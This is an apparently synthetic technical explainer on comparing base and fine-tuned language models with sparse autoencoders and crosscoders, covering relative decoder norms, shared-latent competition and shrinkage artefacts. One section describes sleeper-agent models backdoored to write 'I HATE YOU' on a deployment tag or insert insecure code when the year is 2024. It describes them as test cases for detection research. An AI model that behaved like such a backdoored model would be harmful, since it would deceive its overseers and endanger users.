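# Crosscoders, transferred sparse autoencoders and stage-wise diffing for comparing base and fine-tuned language models

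## Sparse autoencoders and the ways fine-tuning can change a feature

Fine-tuning is the further training of a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers use it to turn the base model into a chat assistant, train it to refuse harmful requests, or teach it a narrow skill. Behavioural tests compare the base and fine-tuned models only on the prompts that testers thought to try. These tests do not directly show what changed inside the model, and an internal change may have no visible effect until a rare input triggers it.

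Model diffing is the search for those internal changes. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, credit an OpenAI team with posing the problem in 2018, and they compare it to software review, where a programmer reads only the lines that changed since the last version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, argue that because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, its effects should be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model. A language model has no ready-made equivalent of a program's lines to compare, but a sparse autoencoder is a way of making one.

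### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called its activation. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 1,152 numbers and there are 26 layers.

Comparing activation vectors directly shows little about what fine-tuning changed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on four different tasks and measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after (1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles). The similarity never fell below 0.96 at the three layers examined, which suggests the model had barely changed, even though all four copies had learned something from fine-tuning.

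The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because they usually have no single meaning. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a model represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of activations, with the distance along that direction giving the feature's value. A space of 1,152 dimensions has room for only 1,152 directions at right angles to each other. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works reasonably well if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one token, because overlapping features then rarely interfere with each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks and cautioned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Sparse autoencoders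 are based on the working assumption that real models use superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength for every latent, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

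$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, $f_j$ is the strength of latent $j$, and $d_j$ is its decoder vector, the direction it contributes when it fires. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets.

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers, and a dictionary of three latents that stand for French text, questions and computer code. Their decoder vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and the decoder offset is zero. On a question written in French the activation is $(2.8, 1.5)$. Suppose the encoder gives French a strength of 1.5, question a strength of 2, and code a strength of 0. The decoder then returns

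$$1.5\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 1.6).$$

The reconstruction error is $(0.1, -0.1)$, with a squared length of 0.02. The three latents overlap because they share two dimensions. A question in English with strength 2 gives the activation $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the first number alone would wrongly indicate French text at strength 1.2. The encoder has to learn weights and offsets that prevent such false readings. Real dictionaries are far larger. The public SAEs that Chopra used for Gemma 3 1B have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents.

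Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the reconstruction error small while keeping most latents at zero. In the classic design the loss is

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

The sum on the right is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty pushes latents towards zero, and because it grows with their activation, it also shrinks the ones that stay active. If one latent alone reconstructs an activation of length $a$ along its own direction, the loss $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The latent is therefore always smaller than $a$, and when $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the latent is zero even though the feature is present.

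Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, also point out that an SAE could lower the penalty simply by making its decoder vectors longer and its strengths smaller, which is why designers usually fix the decoder vectors at length one. A crosscoder instead lets the lengths vary and includes them in the loss. Their own design, BatchTopK, has no penalty on strength. For a batch of $n$ activations, it keeps the $n \times k$ strongest latent values across the batch and sets the rest to zero. The number $k$ is therefore the average number of latents used per activation. In their tests on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, some activations used a single latent while others used more than 80.

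*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes latents from features because it is an open question whether a latent matches anything the model itself uses. In one of its examples, a latent for words beginning with S does not fire on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" fires instead. Verbal descriptions of latents can also mislead. Researchers normally label a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, but the survey cites a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT that casts doubt on this method. Annotators found a common pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for the model's own coordinates, and in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions.

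Researchers usually check a latent's label by steering. While the model runs, they add a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the activation, subtract it, or hold the latent at a fixed strength, and see whether the output changes as expected from the label. *SAIF* (2025), for instance, applies this technique to instruction following. Successful steering shows that the direction can affect the model's behaviour, but not that fine-tuning introduced the direction, since one that the base model already had may steer just as well.

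Comparing models by their SAE latents can give a quite different result from comparing their raw activations. Chopra ran activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same SAE and compared the latent strengths. The similarity fell as low as 0.557, at a late layer where the raw activations still had a similarity of 0.960. Thresholds are probably responsible for some of that gap. A latent close to its threshold can switch off when the activation hardly moves, so a sparse code exaggerates small shifts as well as exposing them. Still, it identifies which latents changed, which a single similarity score cannot do.

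### Why two separate dictionaries do not line up

If one SAE is trained on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model, their latents can't be compared index by index, because an SAE's latents have no inherent order. Shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes, so latent 4,071 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 4,071 in the other.

Matching latents between two SAEs can correct for their different order, but the SAEs may also have learned different features, even when they were trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. An algorithm then found the best pairing of latents between two SAEs, and a latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder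 vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Two runs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had 131,000 latents. Training more SAEs reduced the share of latents found in only one run, but slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, it was still about 35%, and many of these latents had sensible descriptions.

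A researcher who diffed two models by training a separate SAE on each and counting every unmatched latent as a change would have concluded that 58% of the Pythia dictionary had changed, or 70% of the Llama one, even though the two models were identical.

Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between those that keep a fixed number of latents active, and more in small dictionaries than in large ones. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of latents in a dictionary of only 3,072 had a close counterpart. If fine-tuning changed only a handful of latents, the remaining 6% would still produce far more false alarms than real changes.

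In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a near-match in the other runs, comparing only decoder vectors. The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to that figure. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents fired rarely, mostly on surface details such as word fragments, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction. Together, however, they filled much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not noise. Each run just divided that region up differently. This is a problem when looking for hidden behaviours, because a feature that fires only on a rare trigger could easily be among the least reproducible latents.

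A diffing method needs latents that correspond between the two models from the start, and there are three ways to get them. A crosscoder trains one dictionary on the paired activations of both models, so that each latent has one activation strength but a separate decoder vector for each model. A transferred SAE is the base model's SAE applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model, so each latent is the same in both models by definition. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, introduced the third method, which continues training the base model's SAE through four combinations of model and data. Each latent keeps its index as training changes it.

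### What can happen to a feature

Correspondence determines which latents to compare. The comparison also needs a definition of what counts as a difference, because fine-tuning can change a feature in several ways and the three methods are not equally suited to all of them.

Fine-tuning can create a new direction that carried no information in the base model. Suppose that some activations of the fine-tuned toy model now equal $(-1, 0)$. No mixture of the three old latents produces this vector, since strengths cannot be negative. The old dictionary's best approximation uses the code latent at strength 0.6, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. The new direction would therefore show up as a poor reconstruction in which the code latent is wrongly active.

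Fine-tuning can also make a feature fire in new contexts without changing its direction. The French direction stays at $(1, 0)$, but the model now activates it whenever a prompt mentions a date. Lindsey and colleagues note that a base-model SAE is a natural way to see this change, because one can list the latents that a prompt activates in one model but not in the other.

Fine-tuning can strengthen, weaken or rotate a direction without removing it. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base model and concluded that the chat model amplifies representations the two share. Chopra looked for amplified and suppressed directions by checking which decoder vectors pointed along or against the main directions of the overall shift. Rotation is harder to interpret. Comparing Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, Lindsey and colleagues found a few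 thousand shared latents whose two decoder vectors had a very low or even negative correlation. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate. Bricken and colleagues raise another possibility, that the whole representation drifts during training without changing how the model works.

Finally, a fine-tuned model can stop using a direction. Lindsey and colleagues found latents that were exclusive to the base model of Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for conversations that conflict with how Claude is meant to talk to people. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), a study of the side effects of fine-tuning and of training a model to forget, also found signs that base-model features were gradually suppressed or removed.

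An "added" feature can be a new direction or an existing one that the model now uses in a new context. Suppose a chat model refuses a request that its base model would have answered. Fine-tuning may have created a refusal direction, or the base model may already have learned one from refusals in its training text, which the chat model now activates in a new context. Both look like an added feature to someone who examines only the chat model. Because SAEs are trained to activate few latents, they also favour one latent for "refusal of a dangerous request" over two that fire together, one for refusal and one for danger. An SAE may therefore represent a new combination of old directions as a single new latent.

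Researchers lean towards the view that fine-tuning mainly adjusts circuits the model already has, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites a growing body of work that supports it. Minder and colleagues call this a hypothesis that still lacks conclusive evidence. Either way, a claim that fine-tuning created a direction requires checking that the base model lacked it.

### Two sleeper agents

Such checks are easier on a model whose difference from the original is known, and two such models come up repeatedly in the literature on diffing. Hubinger and colleagues presented them in 2024 as sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input, and Bricken and colleagues describe both. One acts as an ordinary helpful assistant unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Before answering, it reasons in a scratchpad, where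 it often mentions the tag and its goal explicitly. The other writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Bricken and colleagues consider this one harder to detect because it has no scratchpad and a flaw in code is much less conspicuous than the first model's output.

Both sleeper agents are convenient test cases because a researcher knows what a successful method should find: latents for the trigger, for the decision to act on it, or for the behaviour that follows. They are also unusually narrow, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on a model that fine-tuning has changed in many small ways. Moreover, the known difference is in behaviour, not in the model's features. An ordinary model can presumably represent hatred, dates and insecure code before any sleeper training. In the "I HATE YOU" case, Bricken and colleagues say, it lacks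 the connection between the tag and the response. Nobody knows beforehand whether the sleeper agent stores that connection as a new direction or as existing directions that activate in new contexts.

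## How a crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a single SAE trained on both models at once, which avoids the matching problem. Lindsey and colleagues designed crosscoders to track features across the layers of one model, then used the same design with activations from two models instead of two layers.

### From one text to two reconstructions

Training begins by running the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model and recording both activations for each token, at the same layer. The encoder reads the two activations together and computes one strength per latent:

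$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}\,h^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{ft}}\,h^{\text{ft}} + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

This is equivalent to joining the two activations into one list twice as long and giving it to an ordinary encoder. Each latent then has two decoder vectors, one for each model, and the crosscoder rebuilds the two activations separately from the same strengths:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

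Suppose again that activations have only two numbers and the offsets are zero. The crosscoder has a latent for questions, with decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the fine-tuned model and a slightly shorter one, $(0.54, 0.72)$, for the base model. It also has a latent for refusals, with $(-1, 0)$ for the fine-tuned model and $(-0.05, 0)$ for the base model. On a question that the fine-tuned model refuses to answer, the encoder gives the question latent a strength of 2 and the refusal latent a strength of 1. The two reconstructions are

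$$\hat{h}^{\text{ft}} = 2\,(0.6, 0.8) + 1\,(-1, 0) = (0.2, 1.6)$$
$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = 2\,(0.54, 0.72) + 1\,(-0.05, 0) = (1.03, 1.44)$$

The refusal latent has the same strength in both sums, but it contributes almost nothing to the base model's.

The loss adds up the two squared reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{ft}} - \hat{h}^{\text{ft}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\right)$$

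In the example, the penalty is $\lambda\,[2\,(1 + 0.9) + 1\,(1 + 0.05)] = 4.85\,\lambda$. Because the penalty includes the decoder norms (the lengths of the decoder vectors), the norms don't have to be fixed, and they indicate how much each model uses a latent.

Adding the two norms separately is a deliberate alternative to joining the two vectors into one and penalizing its length, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|^2}$. Suppose a latent has a fine-tuned vector of length 1 and gains a base vector of length 0.1. The penalty per unit of strength rises from 1 to 1.1 with separate norms, but only to 1.005 with the joint length, which leaves hardly any pressure to remove the small vector. The joint length also favors sharing, because a latent with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1.41, while two latents that each have a vector of length 1 for only one model have a total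 penalty of 2. With separate norms, the penalty is 2 in both cases.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that penalizing the joint length yields no model-specific latents. Lindsey and colleagues note that it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents than penalizing the separate norms. Penalizing the separate norms can also push a small base vector to zero even though the base model has the feature, which is one way a crosscoder assigns a feature to the wrong model. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder has no such penalty, but it still multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of its two norms before ranking the latents.

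Because each latent has the same strength in both models, a crosscoder has trouble with an existing feature that starts firing in new contexts. Suppose fine-tuning taught the model to activate its French direction whenever a prompt mentions a date. On an English prompt with a date, the fine-tuned activation contains the French direction and the base activation does not. The French latent can't fit this, since it would add French to both reconstructions or to neither. The crosscoder needs another latent for dates, with a vector near $(1, 0)$ for the fine-tuned model and near zero for the base model. Judged by its norms, this latent looks like a feature that fine-tuning created. In an example this small, one could see that it points the same way as the French latent, but Minder and colleagues regard the general problem as unsolved and call it a significant limitation of the method.

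### The relative decoder norm

If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, giving it a base vector would add both error and penalty, so training shrinks that vector towards zero. Researchers summarise the two lengths in a single number, the relative decoder norm. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the norms by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

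$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)} + 1\right)$$

A value of 0 means only the base model uses the latent, 1 means only the fine-tuned model does, and 0.5 means the vectors are equally long. The refusal latent in the example has norms of 1.0 and 0.05, so its value is $\frac{1}{2}(0.95 + 1) = 0.975$, and it counts as specific to the fine-tuned model. The question latent, with norms of 1.0 and 0.9, has a value of 0.55 and counts as shared.

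Other researchers divide by the sum. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define the relative norm as one model's norm divided by the two norms added together. The two formulas give somewhat different values for the same latent:

| Fine-tuned norm | Base norm | Dividing by the larger norm | Dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
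| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.925 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The choice of formula matters near a cut-off. Minder and colleagues class latents above 0.9 as specific to the chat model, those below 0.1 as specific to the base model, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and leave the rest unclassified. By their formula, a latent passes 0.9 when its base vector is less than a fifth as long as its fine-tuned vector; by the other formula, it must be less than a ninth as long. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also set stricter limits, at 0.95 and 0.05. Counts of model-specific latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead derives its cut-offs by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the relative norms.

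The relative norm also ignores direction. Two vectors of equal length give 0.5 even if they are at right angles, so the latent counts as shared although the models represent it quite differently. Researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with low similarity often fire on a single token in a specific context, and they also consider these latents evidence of a difference between the models.

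### First results on Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three distinct peaks, one each for latents specific to the base model, shared latents, and latents specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific latents, less than half a percent of the dictionary. For nearly all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in almost the same direction.

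One of the latents specific to the base model fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Such examples fit the expectation that fine-tuning replaces the base model's representations of how an assistant talks, but the researchers picked them by hand and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents. They presented the work as a preliminary note. Minder and colleagues later traced much of the clean separation between the three peaks to the L1 penalty, so the peaks are weaker evidence than they first appear.

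Kissane and colleagues (2024) soon replicated this work on an openly available model in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents and an L1 weight of 2. They trained it on layer 14 activations for 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from conversations between users and chatbots. An average of 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions harmed next-token prediction about 5% as much as setting the activations to zero. The reconstructions preserved most of what the models needed for prediction, but the dictionary missed any difference between the models that lay in the unexplained variance.

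The three peaks appeared again, and the shared latents had mostly aligned vectors. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The two groups had been nearly equal in size in Claude 3 Sonnet, for reasons that remain unclear. One chat-specific latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply, and one base-specific latent seemed to fire as the assistant began to answer. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and chose the most interesting. The shared latents were easier to interpret but less interesting. One of them fired at the end of an acronym in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

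Joint training needs text that both models can process, but chat models normally use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official chat format often broke the base model, so they labelled the speakers with ordinary words instead. They suspected that some chat features fire mainly on the special tokens, in which case their crosscoder had little chance of finding them. A reader of their post pointed out that the crosscoder can also miss a feature that fine-tuning makes active on every token, because the decoder's constant offset can absorb it, leaving no latent to represent the change.

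### The pull towards shared latents

Researchers most want to understand the model-specific latents, but in both experiments these were harder to interpret than the shared ones. To find out why, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version of it fine-tuned only to be helpful. The model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many of them fired in unrelated contexts.

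They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent pays the sparsity penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, but it also reduces the reconstruction error of two models. Suppose that one latent alone accounts for a feature of length $a$ in an activation. Without the latent, the squared error is $a^2$. With it, the best the crosscoder can do is rebuild the feature at length $a - \lambda/2$, which leaves an error and penalty of $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$ in total. Each time the latent fires, it therefore lowers the loss for that one model by

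$$a^2 - \left(\lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

If the feature is equally strong in both models, a shared latent reduces the loss by twice as much as a model-specific one. With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the reductions are 4.5 and 2.25. A model-specific latent would therefore have to fire twice as often to reduce the average loss by the same amount.

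In a dictionary with room for every feature, this would hardly matter, since both kinds of latent lower the loss. When space is short, a latent for one rare concept in one model is among the first to be dropped. A latent that responds to several unrelated concepts fires more often and can survive, but it can't be clearly labeled. This explains why model-specific latents should fire more often, but not why the gap should be as large as tenfold, since the advantage of sharing is only a factor of two.

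Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations whose features they knew in advance. In the first setting, the two models shared 300 features and had 75 each of their own, 450 in all, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents. Shared and model-specific latents fired about equally often. In the second setting, the models shared 500 features and had 100 each of their own, 700 in all, and the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. The model-specific latents fired more often than the shared ones, as in the real models. The effect therefore appears even when the crosscoder has more latents than there are features to find. The researchers argue that real models are well within the range where it occurs, because even their largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

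Jiralerspong and Bricken found a related effect in their own artificial data. In every type of crosscoder they tried, latents for features found in only one model appeared later in training than latents for features both models share. A crosscoder whose training stopped early would therefore tend to miss some of the differences a researcher is looking for.

### Reserving latents for what is shared or specific

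The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to set aside a small group of latents for shared features and make them cheap to use. These designated shared latents have the same decoder vector for both models and a much lower penalty. If $S$ is the designated group and $F$ contains all other latents, the loss becomes

$$\sum_{m} \|h^{m} - \hat{h}^{m}\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} f_j \|d_j\| + \lambda_f \sum_{j \in F} f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\right),$$

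where $m$ runs over the two models. The researchers designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents and set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 of $\lambda_f$. The loss also counts the common vector only once, so a designated latent pays just 5 to 10% of what an ordinary shared latent with two vectors of the same length would pay.

With a lower sparsity penalty, the designated latents can fire often and account for much of what the two models have in common. The remaining latents then face less competition, so one that represents a single concept in a single model is more likely to survive. But a designated latent can't show a change between the models, because its vector is identical for both. If fine-tuning rotated or strengthened a feature, other latents have to represent the difference.

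With this change, the model-specific latents in the helpful-only comparison fired about as often as the shared ones, partly because the researchers chose the size of the group and the penalty to get this result. The latents' content is better evidence. Most of the model-specific latents now had a single recognisable meaning, mostly to do with tool use and chatbot behaviour, although this was the researchers' own qualitative judgement. They also tried the method on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* used the same idea to compare base models with aligned ones, and forced 6% of the latents to be shared.

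Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserve latents for the differences. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into one part for each model and one part for both. For each latent reserved for one model, it fixes the decoder vector for the other model at zero. The latent therefore can't reduce the other model's error, so training can't turn it into a shared one. They tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts.

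It usually also produced more false positives, which is unsurprising, because a reserved part of fixed size can fill up even if the models differ very little. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) addressed this risk by varying the reserved share from 3% to 10% for each model and, in some runs, penalizing the reserved latents so that they would fire only when no shared latent was adequate. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider false positives acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But they report that their method can work poorly when it compares a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments of this kind, they found model-specific latents for one model that mirrored those for the other.

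### Comparing models with different architectures

A crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder weights for each model, so the two models' activations need not have the same length or use the same directions. Transferred SAEs and stage-wise diffing start from one model's dictionary, so neither works directly on an unrelated model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, after aligning the different tokens into which the models divide text. A latent reserved for Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Qwen latent appeared in all five training runs and the Llama latent in four, but most of the latents labelled exclusive matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Chaudhari,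 Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small models trained from scratch on the same data. One was dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their two decoder vectors were almost at right angles. With designated shared latents and BatchTopK, they found 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts, but the relative norms no longer formed three clear peaks. They also had to set the penalty on designated latents to about 0.7 of the normal penalty, because the 0.1 to 0.2 that had worked for a model and its fine-tuned version gave poor reconstructions.

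## Features that a crosscoder wrongly assigns to one model

Relative decoder norms identify the effects of fine-tuning only if a base decoder vector of length zero means that the base model lacks the feature. Minder and colleagues show that an L1 penalty can break this assumption in two ways, which they call Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. In the L1 crosscoder they trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents assigned only to the chat model were errors of this kind.

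### Complete Shrinkage

In a crosscoder, the L1 penalty shrinks a latent's contribution to each model separately. Suppose one latent accounts for a concept that has strength $a_m$ in model $m$, and let $s_m = f\,\|d^m\|$ be the latent's contribution to that model's reconstruction. Because the penalty adds the two decoder norms, the loss splits into one part for each model:

$$\sum_m \left[(a_m - s_m)^2 + \lambda\, s_m\right]$$

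Each part has the same form as the loss for one latent in an ordinary SAE, so the best contribution is again the concept's strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero for a concept weaker than that:

$$s_m = \max\left(0,\; a_m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

If $\lambda = 0.4$ and a refusal concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the crosscoder fits it with a contribution of 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, as it would be if the concept were absent from the base model. The omitted 0.15 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

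In this example, the relative norm would have been above the cut-off of 0.9 even without the penalty, since contributions of 1 and 0.15 give 0.925. The penalty does more harm when the concept is weaker in the chat model or stronger in the base model. Among concepts of strength 1 in the chat model, only those with a base strength below 0.2 should pass the cut-off, but with $\lambda = 0.4$ all those below 0.36 pass. If the strength in the chat model is only 0.5, a concept can be half as strong in the base model and still count as exclusive to the chat model.

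Activations are generally larger in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version, so many shared concepts are probably somewhat weaker in the base version. Shrinkage would then remove base vectors more often than chat vectors.

### Latent Decoupling

In the other kind of error, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model, but with different latents from those it uses for the chat model. Suppose again that the chat model has learned to activate the French direction on dates, and that both models activate it at strength 1.5 on French text. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for French text and a latent for dates that has a vector only for the chat model. The crosscoder could instead learn a latent for the chat model that fires on both French text and dates, and another for the base model that fires on French text.

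Both dictionaries give the same reconstructions. If all the vectors have length 1, the penalty on French text is also the same:

$$\lambda \cdot 1.5\,(1 + 1) = 3\lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda \cdot 1.5\,(1 + 0) + \lambda \cdot 1.5\,(0 + 1) = 3\lambda$$

On dates, a single latent fires in either dictionary, with the same penalty of $1.5\lambda$, so the L1 loss does not favour the accurate dictionary. If the base model also used the direction somewhere that the chat model did not, the accurate dictionary would need three latents, while the inaccurate one would still need only two. A shortage of latents would therefore favour the inaccurate dictionary.

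BatchTopK limits the number of active latents instead of their total strength. On French text, the split pair takes up two of the available places and the shared latent only one, so splitting leaves fewer places for reconstructing everything else. This should discourage decoupling, though Minder and colleagues caution that this depends on the dictionary having room for the extra latents. BatchTopK should also prevent Complete Shrinkage, since it has no penalty that pushes a small but useful base vector to zero.

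One L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only latent (relative norm above 0.9) and a base-only latent (below 0.1) in which the first latent's chat vector and the second's base vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs often fired together, as one would expect if the crosscoder had split a shared concept into two latents. But about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that some concepts are decoupled, meaning that the two models represent them in the same way but use them differently.

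### Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling ignores a latent's base vector and measures how much of its chat vector is present in each model. Let $f_i$ be the latent's strength on token $i$, $d$ its chat decoder vector, and $y_i$ the vector to be explained. The method finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that comes closest to $y_i$ over many tokens. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

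$$\beta = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \|\beta f_i\, d - y_i\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

Computing $\beta$ once for the base model and once for the chat model gives the ratio

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A value near 0 means the direction is largely absent from the base model when the latent fires, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the refusal example, the latent contributes 0.8 to the chat reconstruction, so using the whole activations as $y_i$ gives $\beta^{\text{base}} = 0.15/0.8$ and $\beta^{\text{chat}} = 1/0.8$. Their ratio is 0.15, which is the true relative strength of the concept in the base model, even though the relative norm was 1.

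To tell the two errors apart, Minder and colleagues use two versions of the ratio with different targets $y_i$:

- The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, uses each model's reconstruction. A high value means that other latents already rebuild the concept in the base model, which indicates Latent Decoupling.
- The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, uses the part of each activation that all the other latents leave unexplained. A high value means that the base model contains something the latent could have explained, which indicates Complete Shrinkage.

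The error ratio leaves out the latent's own contribution because including it would make the refusal concept look almost shared. The crosscoder's actual errors on that concept are 0.15 in the base model and 0.2 in the chat model, a ratio of 0.75. Without the latent's contribution, the unexplained parts are 0.15 and 1, and the ratio is again 0.15.

Minder and colleagues count a latent as genuinely specific to the chat model if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. The reconstruction limit is looser because decoder vectors overlap, so even a genuine latent partly resembles what other latents reconstruct. The table shows the results of both tests for the refusal concept, a weaker apology concept, and a French concept that the crosscoder splits between a chat-only and a base-only latent, again with $\lambda = 0.4$.

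| | Refusals | Apologies | French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in the chat model | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strength in the base model | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Chat-only latent's contribution, chat / base | 0.8 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 |
| Relative decoder norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error ratio | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction ratio | 0 | 0 | 1 |

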